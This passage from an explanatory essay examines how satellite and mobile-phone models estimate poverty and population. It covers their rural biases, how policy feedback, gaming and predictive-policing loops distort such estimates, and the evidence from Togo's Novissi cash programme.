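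They then simulated an aid programme for the poorest fifth of areas. Of the areas the model selected nationally, 54 to 71 per cent were among the poorest fifth, compared with 20 per cent for a random draw. The figure was 46 to 65 per cent when the programme covered only urban areas, and 38 to 73 per cent when it covered only rural areas. Many anti-poverty programmes operate only in towns or only in the countryside, so a map's national accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it would work for them.

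The simulated national programmes also misallocated aid between urban and rural areas. In eight of the ten countries, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points too little, largely because shrinkage makes poor rural areas look richer. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas received 2 to 3 points too much. Wealth is less closely tied to urbanisation there, and the model seems to have classed built-up areas as rich and missed the urban poor.

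These biases are fairly small, and they are not always worse than those of other imperfect data. Aiken and colleagues added random errors to the survey figures to make them as inaccurate overall as the satellite predictions. In most countries, the altered figures made rural areas look too rich by more than the satellite model did. The United States and the Philippines were again the exceptions, because the satellite model made rural areas there look too poor.

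A government can reduce the bias by adjusting urban and rural predictions separately or by setting a separate aid cutoff for each. Separate cutoffs brought the division of aid close to what the surveys implied in all ten countries. Adjusting the average predictions helped in many countries but could make the results worse where the main problem was that the predictions missed poor people in cities. Both methods require reliable information on which areas are urban. When Aiken and colleagues used a satellite model to get that information, the division of aid generally did not improve, probably because the wealth predictions already reflected it.

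### Are rural people missing from population maps?

Governments and aid agencies also use maps that divide the world into small squares and estimate how many people live in each. Most of these maps start from a district's census total and use roads, buildings and night lights to estimate where in the district those people live. The population model for Papua New Guinea differs because it had no recent census total to start from.

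*Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) uses dam resettlement records as ground truth for checking five population maps. When a government builds a large dam, it has to move the people who live in the valley, and dam authorities report how many they moved. The paper compares these figures, from 307 rural areas in 35 countries, with map estimates for a year 5 to 9 years before each dam was finished. The map years range from 1975 to 2010.

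| Population map | Difference from the number of people moved (%) |
|---|---|
| WorldPop | −53 |
| GWP | −65 |
| GRUMP | −67 |
| LandScan | −68 |
| GHS-POP | −84 |

WorldPop's error shrank from about −80 per cent for 2000 to −32 per cent for 2010, the last year that could be checked. Part of the problem may lie in the censuses, which raises the question of whether estimates of the world's population miss many people.

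*Billions uncounted?* (Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues, 2026) argues that the maps mostly put rural people in the wrong place instead of leaving them out. If the images do not show a small village, the model assigns its people to the nearest larger settlement, and the district total stays the same. The paper also questions the dam data. In one German project, the authorities bought the settlements soon after planning began, nearly 30 years before the dam was finished, so a map of the valley ten years before completion would correctly show it almost empty. In another, only about 13 people lived in the area, so an estimate of 7 or 8 counts as a large percentage error.

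The sample is also far from representative, since 203 of the 307 areas are in China. Láng-Ritter and colleagues repeated the analysis without the Chinese areas and found similar results overall, but Koebe and colleagues point out that the results for individual maps changed greatly. GRUMP's error shrank from −67 to −12 per cent, while WorldPop's grew from −53 to −71 per cent. This weakens the original recommendation to use WorldPop for large-scale studies.

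The makers of several of the maps have replied too. WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* explains that the maps often treat lakes as fixed and have trouble with settlements since demolished or flooded. For example, if a map of the year 2000 relies on images taken after a valley was flooded, it will show no houses there. WorldPop estimates that displacement by reservoirs affects only 1.2 to 1.9 per cent of the world's rural population. It also reports that differences between the maps largely disappear when the comparison includes land up to five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. But agreement between the maps is weak evidence that they are right, because they rely on much the same censuses.

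The critics are persuasive about the world total, and Láng-Ritter and colleagues have moved towards their position. In a note added to Aalto University's *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, they write that people the maps misplace may still have been counted, and that their study does not estimate the world total.

Putting people in the wrong place is still a problem for anyone working locally. If a map places a village's 1,000 residents in a town five kilometres away, a vaccination team may bring no doses for the village. Errors also occur away from dams. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) compared two of the maps with official Mexican figures and concluded that the maps perform poorly at the edges of cities and in thinly populated areas.

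### Poverty maps compared with censuses

Economists drew detailed poverty maps long before they used satellite images. They use a survey to estimate how a household's spending depends on its size, education and jobs, then apply that relationship to every household in a census. Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez (2023), in *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*, compared such maps with newer ones. They treated a very large Mexican survey from 2015 as a census, so they knew the "true" poverty rate of every municipality in it. They then drew 500 samples from the survey and made maps from each.

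Machine learning produced maps about as good as the traditional ones when it used census data. When it used only public satellite and other geographic data, which is closest to how most researchers make such maps, it performed poorly, and its maps were no better than the traditional ones at directing aid to the poor.

The usual checks can miss this. Researchers often judge a map by its R² or its correlation with survey estimates for small areas, but those estimates are imprecise. If interviewers visit 20 randomly chosen households in a municipality where 30 per cent are poor, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. The World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?* also notes that these measures do not change when a map systematically overestimates or underestimates poverty. The predictions of 22, 40 and 64 for villages at 10, 40 and 80 correlate perfectly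 with the truth, but the poorest village still misses the aid.

A comparison in Malawi was more favourable. In *How accurate is a poverty map based on remote sensing data?*, van der Weide, Blankespoor and colleagues (2024) made one map from a 2010/11 survey and the 2008 census, and another from the same survey and satellite data. The maps showed the same broad pattern of poverty, but their estimates for some small areas differed markedly. The researchers conclude that satellite maps may be good enough for comparing groups of areas but are less reliable for a specific small one. A government could use such a map to divide a budget between regions, but would need more evidence before excluding a particular village.

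Defenders of satellite maps reply that a recent census is often not available. In *Small Area Estimation of Poverty in Four West African Countries*, Edochie, Newhouse and colleagues (2024) mapped poverty in Chad, Guinea, Mali and Niger, where the last censuses dated from 2009 to 2014. They agree that a recent census would be better, but a survey alone is too imprecise at the local level. In a typical surveyed commune in Mali, the survey's standard error was about 40 per cent of the estimate, so a poverty rate of 40 per cent would have a standard error of about 17 points.

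Estimates can also be wrong when they rely on an old census. *On the use of geospatial data in small area estimation* (Tzavidis, Perfetti Villa and Chasiotis, 2026) estimated poverty in Mozambique using the 2007 census instead of the 2017 one. The results agreed less well with the survey, and in some areas, especially urban ones, they put household spending too low and poverty too high. *Small Area Estimation of Monetary Poverty in Mexico Using Satellite Imagery* (Newhouse, Merfeld and colleagues, 2022) concludes that adding satellite images to a survey can improve on existing estimates when the census is old or poverty is changing fast.

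Better methods also help. In simulations by Merfeld and Newhouse, three machine-learning methods were more accurate than the traditional linear model, and their intervals contained the true value about as often as intended. But no method can recover information that isn't in the data. Tzavidis and colleagues stress that satellite data often describe a household's surroundings rather than the household itself. The model receives the same satellite data for a rich family and a poor family in the same grid square.

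### Why the errors persist

These errors matter more because surveys, which could expose them, are rarest where the models have the least information. The DHS, for example, selects areas with a probability proportional to their population. If a country of 20 million people has 600 survey clusters, a remote district of 20,000 would get 0.6 clusters on average, so it may well have none. Violence and bad roads keep interviewers out of other districts. In the survey that Edochie and colleagues used for Mali, interviewers reached only 244 of 704 communes.

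In Burkina Faso, Edochie and colleagues compared their satellite-based estimates with estimates based on a recent census. The two were highly correlated in communes that the survey had covered but only moderately correlated in the rest. The census is an imperfect check, though, because it missed dangerous areas.

The same imbalance exists between countries. In the survey data that Pettersson and colleagues used, Egypt has the highest average wealth score, 59.4, and the most clusters, 7,637. The Central African Republic has the lowest score, 13.5, and only 90 clusters, all from 1994–95. The average across all clusters is 32.6. If the typical k of 0.79 applied, a village with a true score of 13.5 would get a prediction of

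0.79 × 13.5 + 0.21 × 32.6 = 17.5

which makes it look about 30 per cent richer than it is. The real k may well be lower there, since the model has seen so few examples. An early comment by the Center for Global Development pointed out that when researchers moved a satellite model from Malawi to Nigeria, its R² fell to 0.19. Among places near the global poverty line, R² was only about 0.1.

The locations of rural labels are also less exact. To protect people's privacy, the DHS moves the published location of each cluster by up to 2 kilometres in towns and up to 5 in the countryside. A rural village's wealth score can therefore be matched to an image centred on fields or a different village.

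Tests on held-back villages do not reveal these weaknesses. A district without interviews supplies no labels for training or testing, so its errors do not count towards the model's published accuracy. Corrections for shrinkage have the same limitation because analysts estimate k from surveyed villages. If wealth is harder to predict from images in unsurveyed villages, the true k is lower there and the correction is too small.

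## What happens to the estimate when policy acts on it?

Estimating a village's wealth from a satellite image does not change its roofs and roads, but they may change once a ministry starts giving grants to villages that look poor. Policy feedback occurs when decisions based on an estimate affect the signals or outcomes that the estimate uses. It takes three forms: people change their behaviour to get a better result from the model, a policy prevents the outcome that the model predicted, or officials collect data mainly in the places that the model selects.

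### People change the signal

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant this "law" as a humorous, throwaway line, and Goodhart (2006) still used the same wording. He was thinking of the links between the amount of money in the economy and things such as spending and interest rates. Central banks had started to set targets for the growth of money, and Goodhart later recalled that the relationships broke down most severely for the measures they had chosen as targets.

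Goodhart's original claim was about a relationship between two quantities, so it is narrower than the popular version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose a central bank restricts one kind of deposit because rapid growth in such deposits used to come before inflation. Customers move their money into accounts that the restriction does not cover. Growth in the restricted deposits slows, but inflation does not.

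The American economist Robert Lucas made a more general argument in 1976. Economists at the time used equations estimated from past data to predict what a new policy would do. Lucas objected that the numbers in those equations reflect how people behaved under the old policy, and that people change their plans when policy changes. For example, households may have spent 80 cents of every extra dollar of income in the past because most pay rises were permanent. If the government then hands out a one-off rebate, the old equation would overestimate how much they spend, even if nobody is cheating, because people tend to save more of a windfall.

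### Gaming a phone-based score in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya use phone records to decide who gets a loan, and some aid programmes have used similar data to find poor people. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured how people react to being scored this way in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants answered a survey about their income and other characteristics, which supplied the ground truth, and then installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many calls they made.

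In some weeks the researchers paid everyone a flat amount. In others they paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, to find out how easily people could change it. In the last stage they offered up to 1,000 shillings, about 10 dollars, if the app classified a participant as, for example, a high earner. The minimum was 50 shillings, according to the 2026 online appendix by Björkegren and colleagues. Some participants knew only the goal, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for working out their earnings. The standard formula for income, in US cents a week, was

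payment = 301 + 0.625 × calls made − 0.395 × texts sent + 0.065 × texts received

The weights came from the flat-payment weeks, when high earners had made more calls and sent fewer texts. To predict how people would react to the formula, the researchers assumed that they weigh the money against the effort:

change in behaviour = payment per action / cost of changing the behaviour

The measured cost was 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, so texting was much easier to change. The formula should have led a typical participant to send about 11 fewer texts (0.395 / 0.035) and make about one more call (0.625 / 0.48). Participants who saw the formula sent about 18 fewer texts and made about 14 more calls, though both figures are imprecise. Those who knew only the goal sent more texts and made slightly fewer calls, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, but these changes could easily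 be due to chance.

Björkegren and colleagues compared the standard model with one designed to account for gaming. The second model is trained on how people would behave after reacting to it, so it gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change. In the income formula, the penalty for each text sent fell from 0.395 to 0.107 cents, and texts received were no longer used. The table shows the typical gap between the formula's payments and the correct payments based on the survey answers, across all the characteristics tested.

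| Model | Error with formula hidden (dollars) | Error with formula disclosed (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Anticipates gaming | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the formula raised the standard model's error by 23 per cent. If an agency had switched to the other model when it disclosed its formula, its error would have risen by only 9 per cent. Switching slightly reduces accuracy when nobody games the score, since the standard model was slightly more accurate in the flat-payment weeks.

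The pooled result is statistically significant, but for income alone the difference between the two models could be due to chance. Phone use also explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in participants' incomes, so even the better model's errors were about as large as the payments. It is hard to say whether gaming would be a bigger or smaller problem in a real programme. With grants worth hundreds of dollars, people would have a stronger reason to game the score, and they would have more time to learn how. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and then took 30,000 dollars in a day, according to a Bloomberg report that Björkegren and colleagues cite. But few agencies would publish a three-input formula and a calculator for it, and a satellite model with thousands of inputs is harder to game.

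Agencies and companies usually respond to gaming by keeping the formula secret and periodically retraining the model. Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining in an invented population where half the people could easily game the model. The table gives each model's average squared error.

| Model | Error on its training data | Error after people react |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, first version | 0.25 | 4,198 |
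| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| Retrained 1,001 times | 1.57 | 1,101 |
| Anticipates gaming | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The retrained model alternated between giving the behaviour that was easiest to fake a large weight and a small one. When the weight was small, people stopped faking the behaviour, which made it look informative again. The researchers chose the numbers to make the damage large, so the size of the errors means little. But the standard model looked far better than its rival on the training data every time, and an agency that trained the model once and never measured incomes again would have only the 0.25 figure.

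People can also manipulate the ground truth. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an early version of the same paper, cites an experiment in Indonesia in which officials added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16 per cent, apparently to look poorer. To check a poverty score, an agency therefore needs a survey whose answers do not affect anyone's benefits, and respondents have to believe that they don't.

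### Smaller clearings in the Amazon

Brazil's DETER system, launched in May 2004, uses satellite images to find new clearings in the Amazon in near-real time and alerts the environmental authorities, who decide where to send inspectors. Its original version ran until 2017 and issued alerts only for clearings of at least 25 hectares, according to the Climate Policy Initiative (2021). Anyone who knew this could have cleared several smaller plots instead of one large one.

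Clearings did become smaller. In an analysis described by NASA, Michelle Kalamandeen of the University of Leeds compared 2001–2007 with 2008–2014 and found that the number of new clearings larger than 50 hectares fell by 46 per cent, while the number smaller than one hectare rose by 34 per cent. Most of the newer clearings were too small for DETER to detect. Benjamin Jakimow of Humboldt University called the trend "likely partly a strategy to avoid satellite monitoring and enforcement".

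Other explanations are possible. Inspectors may have deterred the large landowners, leaving mostly small farmers who had never cleared 25 hectares at once. More small farmers may have moved in, or the forest that remained near roads may have been in smaller pieces. The sizes of the clearings are weak evidence for evasion. A landowner trying to stay below a limit of 25 hectares could clear 20, but the increase that Kalamandeen reported was in clearings below one hectare, which a single family could manage. Evasion is still possible, because landowners may not have known the exact limit. A better test would be to check whether clearings began to cluster just under 25 hectares after 2004 and stopped doing so once the limit changed.

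Whatever the cause, smaller clearings make the alerts a worse guide to total deforestation. If the alerts cover 70 per cent of the cleared area in one year and 50 per cent a few years later, while the total stays the same, the area under alert falls by 29 per cent and the government may think deforestation has slowed. When Brazil's space research institute, INPE, tested sharper images, 80 per cent of the clearings it detected were smaller than 25 hectares, and these made up 45 per cent of the mapped area. Kalamandeen could detect the shift to smaller clearings because the University of Maryland had made finer forest maps that did not depend on DETER.

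The policy still reduced deforestation despite the smaller clearings. The economists Assunção, Gandour and Rocha estimated the effect of enforcement by using cloud cover, which hides clearings from the satellite and so keeps inspectors away, but has little to do with who wants to cut down trees. They found that monitoring and enforcement reduced deforestation rather than simply pushing it into neighbouring areas. Annual clearing fell by nearly 85 per cent in less than a decade, although DETER was only one part of the government's plan.

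A new version of DETER started in August 2015. Its analysts find damage by looking at the images and sort it into seven types, according to *Beyond Alerts* (Rocha, Gomes and colleagues, 2026). They may notice a new way of clearing forest that an algorithm trained on old examples would miss, but they cannot see damage too small to show up in the images.

### Policy changes the outcome

Even if nobody games the signal, a successful policy can make an accurate model look useless. In a house with a good thermostat, the boiler burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature stays at 20 degrees. Someone who saw only the fuel use and indoor temperature would find no correlation between them, and might conclude that the boiler does not heat the house.

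A central bank can create the same problem. Let inflation be measured as its distance from the target, in percentage points:

inflation = pressure − policy + noise

Pressure is the inflation that would occur if the bank did nothing, policy is how much the bank's interest rates reduce inflation, and noise is everything unpredictable. Suppose an indicator measures pressure perfectly, and the standard deviation is 2 points for pressure and 0.5 points for noise.

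While the bank does nothing, inflation closely follows the indicator, with a correlation of 0.97. A model trained on these data gives the indicator a weight of 1. The bank then uses the model to set policy equal to pressure. The two cancel out, leaving only noise in inflation. Because policy has offset the pressure, the indicator no longer correlates with inflation, and a model retrained on the new data gives it a weight of 0. If the bank trusts the retrained model, it stops reacting to pressure, and the standard deviation of inflation rises from 0.5 to √(2² + 0.5²), or 2.06 points.

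The next retraining brings the weight back to 1, and the cycle starts again. If the model's weight is w and the bank cancels w × pressure, the part left in the data is (1 − w) × pressure, so

next weight = 1 − current weight

Retraining leaves the weight unchanged only when it is 0.5. The model then correctly predicts the half of the pressure that the bank does not offset. But inflation has a standard deviation of 1.12 points, more than twice the lowest the bank could achieve.

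The obvious remedy is to include policy in the model as well, with its own weight:

inflation = a × pressure − b × policy + noise

This fails if the bank has always cancelled pressure exactly. Pressure and policy are then the same number every month, and the data show only that a − b is 0. Weights of 1 and 1, which mean that policy works, fit as well as weights of 0 and 0, which mean that it does nothing. To tell them apart, analysts need either months in which policy departed from its usual rule, perhaps because a decision came late, or evidence from elsewhere about how interest rates affect prices.

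Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, study the related problem of whether a central bank could steer by private forecasts of inflation, taken from professional forecasters or from prices in financial markets. If the bank always does whatever brings the forecast to its target of 2 per cent, and everyone knows this and trusts it to succeed, forecasters will always predict 2 per cent. Their forecasts then contain no information about inflationary pressure, so the bank cannot know what to do to keep inflation at 2 per cent, and the forecasters have no reason to trust it to succeed.

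In a rational expectations equilibrium, people's forecasts are right on average, given how everyone, including the central bank, reacts to them. Bernanke and Woodford find that typically no such equilibrium exists if a central bank strictly targets private forecasts. Looser rules based on forecasts often allow more than one equilibrium, so inflation may depend on what people happen to expect. They conclude that private forecasts can be useful to a central bank, but that it ultimately needs an explicit structural model of how the economy works and reacts to policy.

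This result applies to an extreme case, in which forecasters know the bank's rule and believe in it completely. It does not show that central banks should avoid forecasts altogether. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* later defended the practice of central banks such as those of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand, which make their own projections and take into account how they intend to set interest rates.

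Outside central banking, the agencies that act on an estimate often have no such model and much less data. Suppose a ministry's model estimates that drought has brought 100 districts close to hunger. The ministry sends grain, and a survey three months later finds that children there are eating normally. Without the survey, the ministry would not know even that much, but the survey alone cannot show whether the grain worked or the estimate was a false alarm. If analysts train the model on the survey results, it learns to associate drought with normal eating. They could estimate the grain's effect by comparing districts where it arrived early with similar ones where it arrived late, but only if the survey covers enough of both.

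### Policy decides where measurement happens

Police find more crime in places they patrol. If software then uses their records to decide where to send them next, the places with many patrols get even more. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop by modelling a city with one officer and two districts.

In a simple model, an urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in district A and a black ball for every one in district B. Each morning the police draw a ball at random, put it back and send an officer to the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, the police add another ball of the same colour.

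Suppose first that the districts have the same crime rate. The share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a random level, so no one can ever learn from the records that the rates are the same. How likely each level is depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn started with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

The result is more extreme if the crime rates differ even slightly. If an officer has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a crime on a visit to A and an 11 per cent chance on a visit to B, dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give B about 52 per cent of them. In the model, B's share instead approaches 100 per cent, because every extra patrol in B adds to its lead.

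Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with data from Oakland, California. They took two districts with 609 and 379 recorded incidents and used estimates of drug use, based partly on a public health survey, as the true crime rates. By those estimates, the first district should have received 57 per cent of the patrols, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there. Because residents can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby, adding the crimes they reported to the records made the error smaller but did not eliminate it.

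Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding a larger share of the discovered crimes from places that get more patrols. With two districts, they keep each discovered crime with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Suppose districts A and B both have a crime rate of 10 per cent, and A gets 900 of 1,000 visits. Patrols would discover about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, and the correction would keep about 9 from each.

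| District | Visits | Crimes discovered | Share kept (%) | Crimes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 90 | 9 |

The two districts now correctly look equal. Dividing discovered crimes by visits would also show this without discarding any data, since 90 / 900 and 10 / 100 are both 10 per cent. Statisticians use the same principle when the people in a survey had unequal chances of selection. Ensign and colleagues also tested their correction on PredPol, a commercial policing program, in a simulation. The program's estimates varied wildly and did not settle at the right division of patrols without the correction, but varied around that division when it was applied.

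The correction works only if every district keeps some chance of a visit and somebody records that chance. PredPol usually sends officers to the places with the highest predictions, and a place that never gets a visit has no discovered crimes to reweight. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop and search more people per visit in one district, that district will still appear to have more crime. All these results come from equations and simulations, so they show how the loop can arise but not how strong it is in any real city.

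Health ministries can create the same feedback loop. A ministry that sends most of its malaria tests to the districts where its model estimates the most malaria will find most of its cases there. Using the share of tests that are positive, instead of the number of cases, removes part of the problem but gives no information about districts without tests. This is one reason to send some tests to places picked at random.

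Checking the model against the agency's own records would not expose the loop. Once nearly all patrols go to B, nearly all newly discovered crimes are in B, as the model predicted. In the Oakland simulation, the error was visible only because the estimates of drug use came from a source other than police records.

### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of models that change the data they predict. One of their examples is a bank that considers a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The theory separates two goals that are the same when predictions have no effect:

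- A model is *stable* if no other model would predict better on the data that its own use produces. Retraining leaves it unchanged.
- A model is *optimal* if no other model would have a smaller error once each was in use and had changed the data in its own way.

A biased coin example, with numbers added here, illustrates the difference. The coin would land heads 60 per cent of the time if nobody made a prediction, but each percentage point that a prediction is above 50 raises the chance of heads by a quarter of a point.

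| Model | Predicted chance of heads (%) | Actual chance of heads (%) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 63.3 | 63.3 | 0.232 |
| Optimal | 70.0 | 65.0 | 0.230 |

The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, yet its average error is slightly smaller because they push the coin towards heads, which makes the result easier to predict. A government would usually prefer the stable model, which is calibrated. But neither optimality nor stability depends on whether the outcome is good. For example, a stable model of loan defaults can be perfectly calibrated even if its predictions cause defaults.

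Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

sensitivity < strong convexity / smoothness

Sensitivity is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. Strong convexity is a minimum for how sharply the error curves upwards as the model moves away from its best setting. Smoothness is a limit on how fast the slope of the error changes when the model or the data change. In plainer terms, retraining settles down if people and the economy react weakly enough to the model and the data pin down its best setting clearly enough. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most

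sensitivity × smoothness / strong convexity

If this factor is 0.5, seven rounds of retraining remove more than 99 per cent of the original distance. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

In the inflation example, each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable weight of 0.5 by exactly 1, so the weight keeps jumping between 1 and 0. A more cautious bank could cancel only half the pressure its model predicts. The factor would then be 0.5, and the weight would go from 1 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, eventually settling at two-thirds. At that weight, however, the bank would cancel only a third of the pressure.

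*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (February 2026) proves that, however strongly people react, an agency can reach stability by retraining on all the data collected so far and then choosing at random among the successive models. It also improves on earlier guarantees, which required an amount of data that grew exponentially with the number of variables. But stability may be worth little to a government. In the inflation example, a bank that retrains on all past data settles at the weight of 0.5, where inflation varies more than twice as much as it needs to.

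Without that random choice, the standard guarantees still require people to react weakly, as *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes. Researchers have extended these guarantees to people who react gradually and to several organisations that retrain at the same time. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a similar result for models trained partly on their own output, where retraining settles down if that output makes up a small enough share of the training data. Loosely speaking, the Cleveland Fed easily met this condition when it filled in a single missing month of inflation with its own estimate.

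These guarantees all assume that someone measures the outcome after each new model is introduced. With a factor of 0.5, seven rounds take less than two years if the ground truth is quarterly GDP, but seventy years if it is a census every ten years. An agency also cannot tell whether the factor is 0.5 or 2 until it measures how people react to at least two different models. Björkegren and colleagues could do that in Nairobi because they had surveyed every participant and could assign the formulas at random.

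## When is an unchecked estimate better than none?

Governments often have to act before anyone can run a survey. When lockdowns stopped many people in Togo from working in April 2020, the government wanted to send them money, but it had no register of household incomes. Its last census, in 2011, contained nothing about wealth or poverty. Its cash programme, Novissi, therefore started by using the voter roll, which lists occupations, to pay about 510,000 informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé.

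### Choosing recipients from phone records

Later that year the government and the charity GiveDirectly extended Novissi to the rural poor, whom they could not identify from the voter roll. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped select the recipients, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

Researchers used satellite-based wealth estimates to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. In September 2020 interviewers phoned people thought to live there and completed about 9,000 usable interviews. The researchers used the answers to calculate a proxy means test score, which estimates a household's consumption from facts that are easier to collect, such as its size and possessions. They trained a model to predict this score from records of people's calls, texts, movements and data use, then ran it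 on everyone in the area who had recently used a phone. People whose predicted consumption was below 1.25 dollars a day qualified. They made up the poorest 29 per cent, as many as the budget allowed. Between November 2020 and August 2021 the programme paid 138,589 people about 14 dollars a month.

The table shows, for the rural programme and a simulated national one, how many people each method would have selected out of every 100 who were truly among the poorest 29 per cent.

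| Method | Rural programme | National programme |
|---|---|---|
| Novissi's original occupation rule | 22 | 24 |
| Lottery | 30 | 29 |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 33 | 48 |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39 | 45 |
| Phone model | 47 | 50 |
| Proxy means test of every household | no data | 63 |

In the rural programme, the phone model missed 53 of every 100 of the poorest people, while choosing by canton would have missed 67. The phone model thus cut exclusion errors by 21 per cent, but in the national simulation it cut them by only 4 per cent. Its exclusion errors were 9 to 35 per cent higher than those of methods that need a full register of households, which Togo did not have.

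The 21 per cent figure rests on weaker ground truth than the 4 per cent figure. Nobody could measure consumption in a phone interview, so in the rural comparison "truly poor" is defined by the proxy means test, which captures about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. The phone model was trained on the same test, which may have made it look more accurate than it was. But in the national simulation, which used consumption measured in people's homes, the phone model's advantage also grew when Aiken and colleagues looked only at rural households, so the larger rural advantage is probably real.

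The algorithm was also only one obstacle. About 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 per cent of those who tried succeeded. In rural areas, 71 per cent of men had a phone, but only 33 per cent of women did. The researchers found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they could check this only for households with phone records.

Novissi is strong evidence for using a model in an emergency, but its model had been checked. The researchers had trained and tested it on interviews from a few weeks earlier. When they used a model or phone data about 18 months out of date, the share of selected people who were truly poor fell by 10 to 14 per cent. That loss was nearly as large as the gain from using the model instead of choosing people by area.

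### Did the money help?

Novissi also included a randomised trial. Of the people who qualified by January 2021, 27,673 received monthly payments as soon as they registered, and 21,410 had to wait until June. Interviewers surveyed about 9,500 people from both groups in May, before the second group was paid. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) compares the survey results with estimates based on phone records.

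According to the survey, the payments improved food security by 0.06 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07. These gains are small, enough to move a person from the middle of the unpaid group to about its 52nd or 53rd percentile. Other studies of pandemic payments found gains of about the same size.

The researchers then tried to detect the same effects without interviewing everyone. They trained one set of models on the survey from before the programme and another on the May survey, then used both to predict the welfare of nearly all 49,083 people from their phone use. Both sets estimated an effect on food security of almost exactly zero. The models trained on the May survey detected an improvement in mental health, but it was less than half as large as in the survey and of borderline significance. The models trained on the earlier survey estimated that the payments had reduced people's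 consumption by a statistically significant 0.7 cents a day. A ministry with only these phone-based estimates might have cancelled a programme that the survey showed was working.

The models failed because they could hardly predict food security at all. They explained at most 0.8 per cent of its variation, and shrinkage cuts a measured effect to roughly that share of the true one. A gain of 0.06 standard deviations becomes

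0.008 × 0.06 = 0.0005

which is far too small to detect. Phone records say more about lasting differences between people, such as where they live and whether they own a smartphone, and 14 dollars a month changes neither. Apart from records of the mobile payments themselves, the phone data barely distinguished people who had received money from people who had not.

A model that can rank people by poverty may therefore be unable to show whether a policy has made them less poor. Its ability to do so also depends on the size of the change. Aiken and colleagues cite a study in Kenya in which families received a single payment of 1,000 dollars. Satellite-based estimates of housing quality showed effects similar to those in surveys, though with more noise. A payment that large can buy a new roof, which is visible in satellite images.

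Later research confirms that some kinds of hardship are much harder to predict than others. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) used the same methods in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation between predicted and surveyed values ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 for an index of household possessions, but only from 0.04 to 0.17 for food security. Even the best food security model explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. Predictions were also less accurate within rural or urban areas than across a whole country. The study could not test whether phone data reveal changes over time, because it had only one survey per country.

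### What accuracy costs

A less accurate method can do more good if it leaves more money for the payments. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compare phone models with proxy means tests in Bangladesh and Togo on this basis. They assume that an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a person who consumes half as much, so missing the very poorest greatly reduces the measured benefit. The table shows this benefit as a percentage of what perfect, free targeting would achieve.

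| | Bangladesh | Togo |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per household screened | $50 | $24 |
| Poorest households found by proxy means test (%) | 52 | 63 |
| Poorest households found by phone model (%) | 32 | 50 |
| Payment per household, proxy means test | $229 | $78 |
| Payment per household, phone model | $236 | $82 |
| Benefit, proxy means test (%) | 58.5 | 65.7 |
| Benefit, phone model (%) | 45.1 | 68.1 |

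The proxy means test was more accurate in both countries, but in Togo the phone model came out slightly ahead because it was cheaper. Its advantage there may be larger, because the screening cost used for Togo works out at 1.25 dollars a household plus fixed costs, while the paper elsewhere puts the cost at 4 dollars.

Whether phone models do more good than household surveys depends mostly on how much a programme can spend per household it has to screen. With a typical survey cost of 4 dollars, phone models do more good below a budget of about 15 dollars per household if they perform as in Bangladesh, and below 51 dollars if they perform as in Togo. Of 95 countries, 10 have social assistance budgets under the lower limit and another 19 fall between the two. Phone models would thus be the better choice in at most 29 countries (about 30 per cent), and visiting households would be better in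 the other 66.

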